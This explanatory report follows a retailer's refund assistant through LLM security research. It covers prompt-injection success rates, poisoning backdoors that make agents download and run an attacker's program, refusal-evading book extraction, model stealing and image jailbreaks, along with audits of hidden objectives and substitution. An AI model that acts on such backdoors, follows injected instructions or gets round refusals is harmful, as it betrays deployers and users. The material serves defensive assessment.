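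The same model can also score differently on different tests. The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.5% per attempt in the competition, 2.5% when the organisers replayed successful attacks from all the models, and 4.7% on Gray Swan's earlier benchmark of strong attacks.

According to TechFeed, Anthropic developed the newer benchmark with Gray Swan, AISI and AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, and it replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had almost reached the best possible score. Anthropic's models lead on the new benchmark, which the company helped design, although two government institutes also took part.

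In late 2026, Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares the safety of AI models, which it says it funds itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, with Anthropic's models close behind, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A retailer that switched to one of these open-weight models to examine its weights would get an LLM that strangers can hijack much more easily.

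OpenAI's results show the same gap between direct and indirect attacks as the first competition. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% robust to indirect injection. The indirect failure rate of 2.87% is almost 290 times the direct rate of 0.01%. These scores come from OpenAI's own tests, so they aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's rates within 15 attempts.

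The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. These scenarios were not drawn at random from the situations such agents will meet, so the result does not establish how often attacks would succeed in use. Even with random draws, the zero-failure bound would support only a claim that attackers as capable and persistent as those in the test succeed in fewer than 2.3% of situations.

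### Are newer models harder to attack?

The best recent models resist more attacks. On one benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. But newer models are not always much better, and GPT-5.6 Sol, at 20.0%, barely improved on GPT-5.5, at 20.8%. For jailbreaks, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers. This improvement did not continue with its successor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the models' refusals "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

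General ability also doesn't explain much of the difference in how well models resist prompt injection. Across the models in their competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between scores on a difficult science test and resistance to injection, and it could easily have arisen by chance. They attribute the differences mainly to how each developer trains its models, and the retailer cannot inspect that training.

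The improvement is also mostly in the average case. A benchmark with 1,130 fixed attacks measures how well old attacks work on a new model, and the replayed attacks in the competition showed that attacks developed on weak models transfer badly to strong ones. Attacks aimed at a particular model can do much better. On the fixed set, a single attempt on Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time. VentureBeat reports that Shade, an adaptive attack program made by Gray Swan, succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts when the same model was writing code, or 2.09% with safeguards. The scenarios differ, so adaptation may not account for the whole gap. But the system card for Opus 4.6, published a few months earlier, gave a rate of zero for writing code. These figures alone cannot show whether the newer model was weaker or the attack was stronger.

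How much this matters to the retailer depends on whether attackers work alone. If 200 dishonest customers a year each make 15 attempts, and the benchmark rates apply to refunds, about 40 would succeed against a model with a 20% rate and about four against one with a 2% rate. That saving is worthwhile even if the worst case hasn't improved.

The calculation changes if one of the four posts the successful email online. Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, and they worked at least half the time. Anyone who copied an email that reliable would need about two attempts on average, so the retailer could pay most of the 200.

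## Known classifier attacks tried on generative models

Emails are only one way to attack the retailer's systems. Researchers have also attacked classifiers by corrupting their training data, working out what the training data contained, copying the models, and altering pictures so that the classifiers mislabelled them. They have since tried all four attacks on generative models, with mixed results.

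### Planting a backdoor in the training data

In 2017, Xinyun Chen and others reported in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that about 50 planted examples could put a backdoor in a face-recognition system. An attacker might add photographs of people wearing a particular pair of glasses to the training data, all labelled with the name of an authorised user. The trained system then usually gives that name to strangers who wear the glasses.

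An LLM trains on far more data than a typical classifier, which might be expected to dilute a few planted documents. Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of planted documents or only on their number. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that has learned this backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

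A hundred documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every size. They averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the largest corpus was

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-6}$$

or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that corpus would have to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, or whether so few documents could plant a behaviour more complex than producing gibberish, such as paying a forbidden refund. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it.

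Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied both questions on smaller models. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were planted, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that type computer commands. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website. In one version, the trigger is a rare string of characters that the attacker must place in something the agent reads. The other version responds to any file path containing the word "anthropic", which a user at the targeted company might type without the attacker's help.

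| Model size | File path in the user's own request | Rare string in text the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures give the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 runs produced the command, so a single run would succeed less often. The planted documents that worked best stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a programmer's note about a routine fix, and did not look like attacks. When the planted documents were instead sample conversations demonstrating the behaviour, the 92.7% fell to 3.2%.

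The attack needed far more than 250 documents, however. Hu and colleagues planted about 500,000, or 0.1% of the corpus. In a single training run with only 2,500, the largest model produced the command for 1.4% of prompts containing the rare string. Those 2,500 documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that had reliably made models produce gibberish. The two experiments differ in several ways, but they clearly don't establish that 250 documents are enough to control an agent.

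An attacker must also get the documents into the corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing so by posting comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. When they simulated posting there, 71.9% of the comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters:

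$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

To get 250 documents into the corpus, an attacker would therefore have to post about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automation. This estimate is based on one developer's published filters, and other developers' may be stricter or looser.

Evidence on whether later training removes the poison is mixed. Graf and colleagues planted opinions with no trigger, such as a preference for Citroën over Renault. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the planted text shifted preferences by 19 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after clean instruction training. Larger models kept less of the effect in this experiment but more in the one by Hu and colleagues. Perhaps ordinary training examples correct a general opinion but seldom affect a rule about a rare trigger. However, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*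 (2026) reports a result this doesn't explain, in which clean training on human preferences deactivated a triggered backdoor planted during fine-tuning. The same kind of training made almost no difference in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

Poisoning therefore also works on LLMs, but in a different form. A small number of documents can plant a simple behaviour in a raw model, but nobody has shown that they can plant a harmful action in a finished commercial one. The supplier is best placed to test for this because it can search the training data and train comparison models. However, Rando and colleagues note that a single training run can cost millions of dollars, which limits even the supplier's testing.

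The retailer has very little chance of detecting the poisoning by testing. Hu and colleagues found that poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ability tests and never produced the command on an ordinary set of test prompts, so a normal acceptance test would miss the poisoning. Searching for the trigger is hopeless if the attacker chose it well, and the theorem on undetectable backdoors shows that in some cases no efficient search can succeed.

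The retailer has more control if it fine-tunes an LLM on its own correspondence. Souly and colleagues found that the number of planted examples also determines whether an attack succeeds at this stage, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Adding more genuine correspondence would therefore be a poor defence. Checking who wrote the replies would work better, because a customer can send in a trigger but normally can't write the reply that the model learns.

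### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference can expose private facts even if the attacker never sees the record. If a hospital trained a classifier only on patients with one disease, an attacker who learned that someone's record was in the training data would also learn that person's diagnosis. The attack works because models tend to make predictions with higher confidence on examples they were trained on.

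Reza Shokri and others introduced membership inference for classifiers in 2017. Their attacker trains several shadow models that imitate the target, using data of the same kind. Since the attacker knows what each shadow model was trained on, they can learn how a model's outputs differ between its training data and other data. Hui, Yang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Practical Blind Membership Inference Attack via Differential Comparisons* that success depends heavily on how closely the shadow models resemble the target.

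Testing such an attack on a classifier is simple. Researchers split a dataset at random, train the model on one half, and ask the attacker to tell the halves apart. Because the split was random, an attacker who does better than guessing must have learned something from the model.

LLM suppliers rarely publish their training data and don't set aside a random half for outsiders to test with. Researchers therefore assembled groups of members (texts in the training data) and non-members (texts outside it) after the model was trained. One widely used test took Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as members and pages about events after 2023 as non-members, so an attack could succeed just by recognising which texts were older.

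Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how serious this flaw was in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They wrote simple programs that guessed membership from the text alone, without querying any model, and these beat the best reported attacks on eight published test sets. On the Wikipedia test, their program identified 94.7% of members while wrongly flagging 5% of non-members, and the best reported attack identified 43.2%. Even a one-month gap between the groups helped, because new topics appear so quickly. The published successes were therefore no evidence that LLMs leak membership, though the flaw does not prove that they don't.

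Later studies restored the random split by training their own models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 reference models, which serve as shadow models, with up to a billion parameters. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. With ordinary training, where a model sees each text once, the highest AUC was 0.699, and the AUC for the billion-parameter model was 0.553. When they trained one model for ten passes over the same data, the AUC rose to 0.797.

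Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, used an even closer comparison. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published its training data and the order in which it was used. The only change was to insert one randomly chosen document from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The official model, trained without the insertions, shows how the new one would otherwise have behaved.

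Even with this nearly perfect reference, which no real attacker would have, the attack's AUC was 0.767 for documents inserted once. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-members, the attack identified only 3.8% of members. If 100 of 10,000 documents were in the training data, it would find about four of them and raise 99 false alarms. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of text identified 31.4% of members. Papers inserted between four and eight times became detectable in most cases.

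The same evidence is much stronger for a whole collection. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 pairs of documents would give an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Each pair matches a document from the collection with a similar one that the model certainly did not see. The calculation also assumes a close reference model. With only an earlier published version of the model as the reference, it would take 87 pairs.

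These models are small, but the attack doesn't seem to work well on larger ones either. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They first matched the two groups of text so closely that a program reading only the text could not tell them apart better than chance. The best attacks averaged an AUC of 0.68. Scores rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off. Sets of school mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text.

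Membership inference has not been shown to work usefully on a single record that an LLM saw once. It does work on collections of records and on repeated records, but only for a tester with far more access than most deployers have. All these attacks need the probabilities the model assigned to each token, and the strongest also need a reference model. A supplier has both, but a retailer whose hosted LLM returns only text has neither.

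If a supplier offers to fine-tune a model on the retailer's emails, the retailer could first withhold a random half. This would create the random split between training and held-out data that early LLM studies lacked. The retailer would still need the supplier to provide token probabilities and the model as it was before fine-tuning.

### Getting the text itself back

An attacker may want to recover training data, but a classifier can reveal only a little of it. In 2015, Matt Fredrikson and others reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition system by searching for the image that the system most confidently matched to a given name. Such a search produces a typical image for that name, which may not match any photograph in the training set.

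An LLM can reproduce its training text word for word. The standard test prompts the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it produces the other 50 exactly. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports that some Llama models had memorised certain books so thoroughly that a single short prompt was enough to reconstruct a whole book.

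Suppliers train hosted models to refuse such requests and may also filter their output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested those safeguards on four hosted models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and then repeatedly asked for more. If a model refused, they randomly varied the spelling and word order of the request until the model complied. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost exactly.

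| Model | Request variations tried | Share of the first Harry Potter book recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

Ahmed and colleagues warn that these are single runs with different settings, so the results can't be used to rank the models. The book is also an extreme case, since most experiments across the eleven copyrighted books they tried recovered 10% or less. Copies and quotations of a famous novel appear all over the web, whereas a customer's complaint probably appears once.

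A model that passes an extraction test may still reveal whether a record was in its training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their membership inference attack on one small model rated most likely to be members of the training set. Of these, 713 were members, but the researchers could not extract any of them. They estimated that even the easiest would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

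Extraction attacks also work on LLMs, where they are a more serious risk than for classifiers because an LLM can output the record itself. Extraction is also the easiest privacy attack for a deployer to test. The retailer can prompt a hosted LLM with the first half of its own confidential documents and check whether the LLM completes them. If it completes one, that is strong evidence of a leak, provided the text isn't available elsewhere and the LLM could not have guessed it. If it completes none, that is much weaker evidence that nothing has leaked, since GPT-4.1 gave nothing useful until the researchers had tried thousands of variations. The retailer can't test for records it doesn't hold, such as another company's customer list, so it depends on the supplier for those.

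### Copying the model

Some classifiers are easy to steal through queries alone. The formula for logistic regression, given earlier, can be rearranged as

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = w \cdot x + b$$

Each query with a known input $x$ and a reported probability $P$ gives one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and constant $b$. A filter with 1,000 features has 1,001 unknowns, so an attacker can solve for them exactly with 1,001 suitable queries. In 2016, Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this and other methods on commercial prediction services from Amazon and BigML. This method would not work on the retailer's current filter because the filter does not report probabilities to spammers.

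The same algebra recovers one layer of an LLM. Just before choosing a token, the model holds a list of $d$ internal numbers, $h$. It multiplies them by a matrix $W$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to give each token a score:

$$z = W h$$

The list $z$ may contain 100,000 scores, but all of them depend on the same $d$ numbers. An attacker who collects more than $d$ such lists from different prompts can count how many are independent of one another, which gives $d$. The attacker can then calculate $W$, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and others did this to two small OpenAI models for less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*). OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

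In Llama 3.1 405B, this layer's matrix has about 2.1 billion entries, or 0.5% of the parameters. No comparable calculation is known for the other layers, so it has not been shown that an entire LLM can be stolen through queries.

A competitor can instead train its own model on the target's replies. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested this with ChatGPT and found that the copies picked up its style but gained little ability on tasks that the training examples didn't cover. Outputs that include worked reasoning may be more valuable. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that it had improved several smaller open-weight models by training them on about 800,000 samples prepared with its R1 model. This was not theft, however, because DeepSeek had full access to R1. A copier has less to learn from when the supplier hides its model's reasoning.

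Theft therefore carries over to generative models as imitation of the model's behaviour. The supplier is the main victim and the party best able to test for it, since it sees every customer's queries and can look for systematic copying. The retailer can test how much its own filter reveals. It owns no model weights in the assistant that could be stolen, but someone could train an imitation on the assistant's replies and use it to practise refund emails. How well those emails would work on the real assistant is unknown.

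### Altered pictures

Customers often send the retailer photographs of damaged goods, so its assistant may need an LLM that reads images. Such a model converts a picture into lists of numbers and processes them together with the text. An attacker who has the model's weights can therefore use the oldest attack on classifiers again, following the gradient to decide how to change the picture.

Small changes to images still work against generative models when the attacker has the weights. In *Are Aligned Neural Networks Adversarially Aligned?* (2023), Carlini and others altered images so that several open-weight models wrote abusive text they would normally avoid. The text attacks of the time were much less reliable. Letting an LLM accept images therefore makes it easier to attack, even if its handling of text stays the same.

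An attacker without the weights has to prepare the picture on an open-weight model and hope that it also works on the hosted one. Results depend on the attacker's goal. Yinpeng Dong and others found in 2023 that pictures prepared this way made Google's Bard describe them wrongly 22% of the time. In 2025, Zhaoyi Li and others reported success rates above 90% in making GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1 describe a different scene chosen by the attacker, with changes of at most 16 steps per colour value.

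Pictures meant to make a model obey a harmful request transfer between models much less well than pictures meant to make it see a false scene. Rylan Schaeffer and others tested such requests on more than 40 open-weight models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024). A picture that worked on one model seldom worked on another unless the two were very similar. One possible reason is that many models convert images into numbers in similar ways, so the same false scene misleads them all, but each supplier trains its own model to refuse harmful requests.

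The attack works almost unchanged on open-weight models. Attacks that cause false descriptions have also transferred to hosted models, but jailbreaks have not been shown to transfer reliably, and none of these experiments covers the hosted models of 2026. The retailer has more reason to worry about false descriptions, because a customer who wants a refund for an intact kettle needs the assistant to report a crack, not to break a rule. That customer could also edit a crack into the photograph with ordinary software, which would fool human staff as well.

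A supplier can test for this attack using the model's full weights. The retailer can run a weaker test by preparing pictures on several open-weight models and sending the pictures to its assistant. A failed attack is again only weak evidence of safety.

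## Testing a supplier's model from outside

When the retailer relies on any test of its assistant, it assumes that the LLM it tested is the one now answering customers. An engineer can easily check the same assumption for the spam filter by comparing the checksum of the tested weights with that of the file on the mail server. A checksum is a short number computed from a file that almost certainly changes if the file changes. The retailer has no file to check for a hosted LLM, only the model name on its bill and the LLM's replies.

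### Three causes of changed replies

A supplier may bill for one model and secretly run a cheaper one. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of companies that resell access to well-known models. In that survey, 11 of 24 endpoints (each one provider's network address for one model) failed an identity check. One reseller had replaced GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model.

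An unannounced update is a different case, in which the developer keeps the model's name but changes its weights, perhaps to block a new jailbreak.

The supplier can also change how it serves the model without changing the model itself. It may store the weights at lower precision or add a hidden system prompt. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of 75 endpoints reported token counts that deviated from what the model's official format should produce. Faults have similar effects. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

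All three causes look alike from outside because each shifts the distribution of replies. Each can also make old test results wrong, so the retailer needs to detect the shift before looking for its cause.

### Comparing two sets of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The tester collects replies to the same prompts from the supplier and from a reference. The reference might be the published weights running on the tester's own computer, or the supplier's endpoint at an earlier date. The null hypothesis is that both sets of replies come from the same distribution.

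To measure how similar two replies are, a program counts the positions at which they have the same token. It averages this count over pairs of reference replies ($\bar k_{PP}$), pairs of supplier replies ($\bar k_{QQ}$) and mixed pairs ($\bar k_{PQ}$), always comparing replies to the same prompt. The test statistic is

$$D = \bar k_{PP} + \bar k_{QQ} - 2\,\bar k_{PQ}$$

Suppose replies from the same source agree at 12 positions on average and replies from different sources at 10. Then $D$ is $12 + 12 - 20 = 4$, whereas two identical models would give a value near zero. To find out how often chance alone would produce a value this large, the program shuffles all the replies into two new sets, recalculates $D$, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 4 or more, the tester concludes that the distributions differ.

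With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected compression or watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

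The test is much weaker when a supplier substitutes only some of the replies. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed replies from a compressed model with replies from the original. When 20% came from the compressed model, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would for an honest supplier. On smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from the compressed version. Ordinary ability tests did no better, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a widely used knowledge test before compression and 77.8% after it.

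A dishonest supplier could also recognise a tester's repeated prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that avoids this by using ordinary user requests and sending each only once. For each request, the tester generates many replies on a local copy of the model, scores them and the supplier's reply, and finds where the supplier's reply ranks. If the models are the same, the ranks across many requests should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The local copy requires the model's weights, so the test works only for open-weight models.

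### Tracking probabilities from a single token

Rerunning a two-sample test on whole replies every hour is expensive. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, instead send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely tokens. These numbers fluctuate even when the model is unchanged, so the method averages each token's log-probability over several requests and compares the averages from two periods:

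$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $n$ is the number of different tokens observed, and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in March and −0.6, −1.1 and −2.6 in May, $S$ is $(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4)/3 = 0.2$. As before, shuffling the requests between the periods shows how often chance would produce a value this large.

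The researchers made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models and compared three methods of detecting the alterations. The AUC in the table measures how well a method separates altered models from unaltered ones. The cost is for hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |
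| Multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |

Tracking could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It works because most changes to a model alter all its weights, so even the reply to an unrelated letter shifts slightly. All three methods had trouble with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that makes much smaller changes.

The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned them. A supplier can also hinder testing. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when customers reached them through OpenRouter, which makes each check more expensive.

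Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, on 29 endpoints. That is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at this rate, an endpoint has a 58% chance of at least one change in a year. The rate could be too low because the researchers ignored small shifts, but they also had no independent record of what had changed. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

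Providers differed widely. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. By the reasoning behind the zero-failure bound, this supports a rate below about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, if changes on different endpoints are independent. They may not be, because one new piece of software can affect every model a provider hosts.

### Detecting changes from text alone

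If the retailer's supplier returns only text, the retailer can use a later method from Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues. With the temperature at zero, most prompts always produce the same first token. For a few prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, the two most probable first tokens have nearly equal probabilities, so the reply can start with either. A tiny change to the weights makes one clearly more probable, and then only that one appears.

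One border input is not enough, because an unchanged model that picks between two tokens with equal probability will return the same token for three requests a quarter of the time. With five border inputs, the chance of this happening for all five is $(1/4)^5$, or about 0.1%. The researchers use five border inputs with three requests each, and estimate that hourly monitoring would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

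They found border inputs on 78% of 131 endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and identified lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. A retailer that read the changelog would have known about this change without testing. The other seven changes had no such direct confirmation.

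### The many honest ways to serve one model

A test that detects every small difference will also flag suppliers that are serving the model they claim to serve. Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models with unchanged weights and three different system messages, one of them a single space. Model equality testing wrongly indicated a different model in ten of these 15 comparisons, and the rank-based test did so in eight.

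Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, an October 2026 preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, therefore compare the supplier with many legitimate configurations of the claimed model. These include different temperatures, default prompts, levels of compression and penalties for repeating words. The test has three steps:

1. Run each of the supplier's replies through a local copy of the claimed model, and calculate how much more surprising the reply is than a typical reply from that model, measured in standard deviations.
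2. Find the temperature setting at which these scores average zero, so that a harmless shift across all the replies cancels out.
3. Count the replies that still score above 3, and raise an alarm if there are more than an honest configuration would usually produce.

The limit in the third step was between five and eight replies out of 200. This limit works because changing the temperature makes all the replies slightly unusual, while substituting another model makes some of them very unusual.

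Mei and colleagues checked 26 endpoints that they considered honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and nine for Gemma-4-31B-it. The highest false alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. They judged honesty from each provider's documentation and a short probe, so the baseline could include an undisclosed substitution.

They also constructed audits in which a cheaper model wrote 10% of 200 replies. The test detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never did in one setting, where the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model, running on its developer's own platform and writing long replies with the default settings. Doubling the number of requests to 400 did not help, and even when the old model wrote a quarter of the replies, the test detected it only 7% of the time. When another provider served the same old model and it wrote 10% of the replies, the test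 detected it 69% of the time.

Substitution on this scale can matter to the retailer. Suppose the genuine model issues a forbidden refund once in 2,000 emails and the substitute does so once in 50. If the substitute answers 10% of emails, the overall rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.0005 + 0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.00245$$

or almost five times the rate that the retailer measured.

The method needs the claimed model's weights to calculate how surprising a reply is, so it cannot verify the identity of a closed model. For closed models bought through a reseller, Wang and colleagues partly solve this by using the developer's official service as the reference. They give the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and record which one it chooses. The test wrongly reported a substitution in only one of the 15 comparisons with altered system messages. It also distinguished all 36 pairs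 of nine OpenAI models, but missed substitution when the genuine model still answered half of the requests.

Because the tool test tolerates hidden prompts, it is fair to suppliers but less useful to the retailer. A hidden prompt could change how the assistant handles refunds without changing which calendar it tends to choose. If the retailer buys directly from the developer, it also has no independent reference, so it can find out that the model has changed since March but not whether the March model was the one advertised.

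Hardware could provide stronger evidence. Cai and colleagues discuss processors that run software in a protected area and sign a record of exactly which code and weights they loaded. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by less than 3%. But the supplier has to offer the service, and someone trustworthy has to publish the checksum of the genuine weights.

### What queries cannot reveal

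An unchanged model may still be poorly tested. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and others argue that an auditor who can only send queries will miss important problems. For example, a refusal may come from a separate filter while the model behind it remains unsafe. With access to the weights, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently, examine the model's internal computations and fine-tune it to bring out hidden abilities. Casper and others also want auditors to see documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

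Experiments partly support the view that query access alone limits what testers can find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. Because only one team was limited to queries, its failure may partly reflect skill. The experiment also doesn't show how much the weights helped the other teams and how much the training data did. Also in 2025, Zora Che and others found that attacks which altered a model's weights or internal values gave conservative estimates of how well unfamiliar prompt attacks would work.

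The claim that access to the weights makes attacks stronger is less well supported for text, because Nasr and colleagues broke most of the twelve defences they tested without using gradient attacks. Even full access doesn't guarantee that a tester will find a backdoor, as the theorem on undetectable backdoors shows.

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that an auditor needs at least query access, and that the claim under test should determine what else the auditor needs. For example, the retailer can test a claim about forbidden refunds by emailing its own assistant and checking the payment records. To test a claim that the model has no hidden objective, or that nobody poisoned its training data, the retailer needs evidence that only the supplier can provide.

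### When the retailer changes the model itself

Many suppliers let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples, which can weaken the safeguards that the supplier tested. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and others fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with almost any harmful request. An honest deployer can also weaken the safeguards by accident. In the same study, fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers, raised the share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo answered from about 5% to about 32%, and the share that Llama 2 7B Chat answered from under 1% to about 16%. A supplier that screens customers' data for harmful examples would find few in such a collection.

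The choice of harmless examples also matters. Luxi He and others (2024) picked the 100 whose effect on Llama 2 7B Chat was most like that of harmful examples. After fine-tuning on them, the model complied with over 70% of harmful requests, compared with under 20% after training on a random selection. Many of the chosen examples were lists or mathematics problems, which a human reviewer would have no reason to remove. One simple precaution is to leave the safety prompt out during fine-tuning and add it when the model is in use. Kaifeng Lyu and others (2024) found that models kept more of their refusals when developers did this.

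Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it answers unrelated questions. Jan Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time. The retailer's correspondence contains nothing as bad as that code, but it may include many letters in which staff bent the refund policy to placate a customer, and a model trained on them could learn to do the same.

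These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may keep their safeguards better. None measured resistance to forbidden refunds. Even so, a supplier's published safety results describe the model before the retailer fine-tuned it, so the retailer should run the same harmful requests and attack emails before and after fine-tuning. Comparing results on identical inputs can reveal damage that would not show up in two separate averages.

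### Which refund tests to rerun

Suppose the retailer's monitor detects a change in the hosted LLM. Some evidence in the assurance case survives, because it never depended on the LLM. What else survives depends on the cause:

| Evidence | After compression | After a new hidden prompt | After a new model or an unexplained change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that a refund never exceeds the price paid | Keep | Keep | Keep |
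| Failure rate on randomly drawn emails | Rerun | Rerun | Rerun |
| Judge model's catch rate | Check a small sample | Check a small sample | Measure again with human labels |
| Attacks aimed at a forbidden refund | Rerun | Rerun | Rerun, with new attacks designed for this model |
| Search for memorised confidential documents | Keep | Rerun | Rerun |

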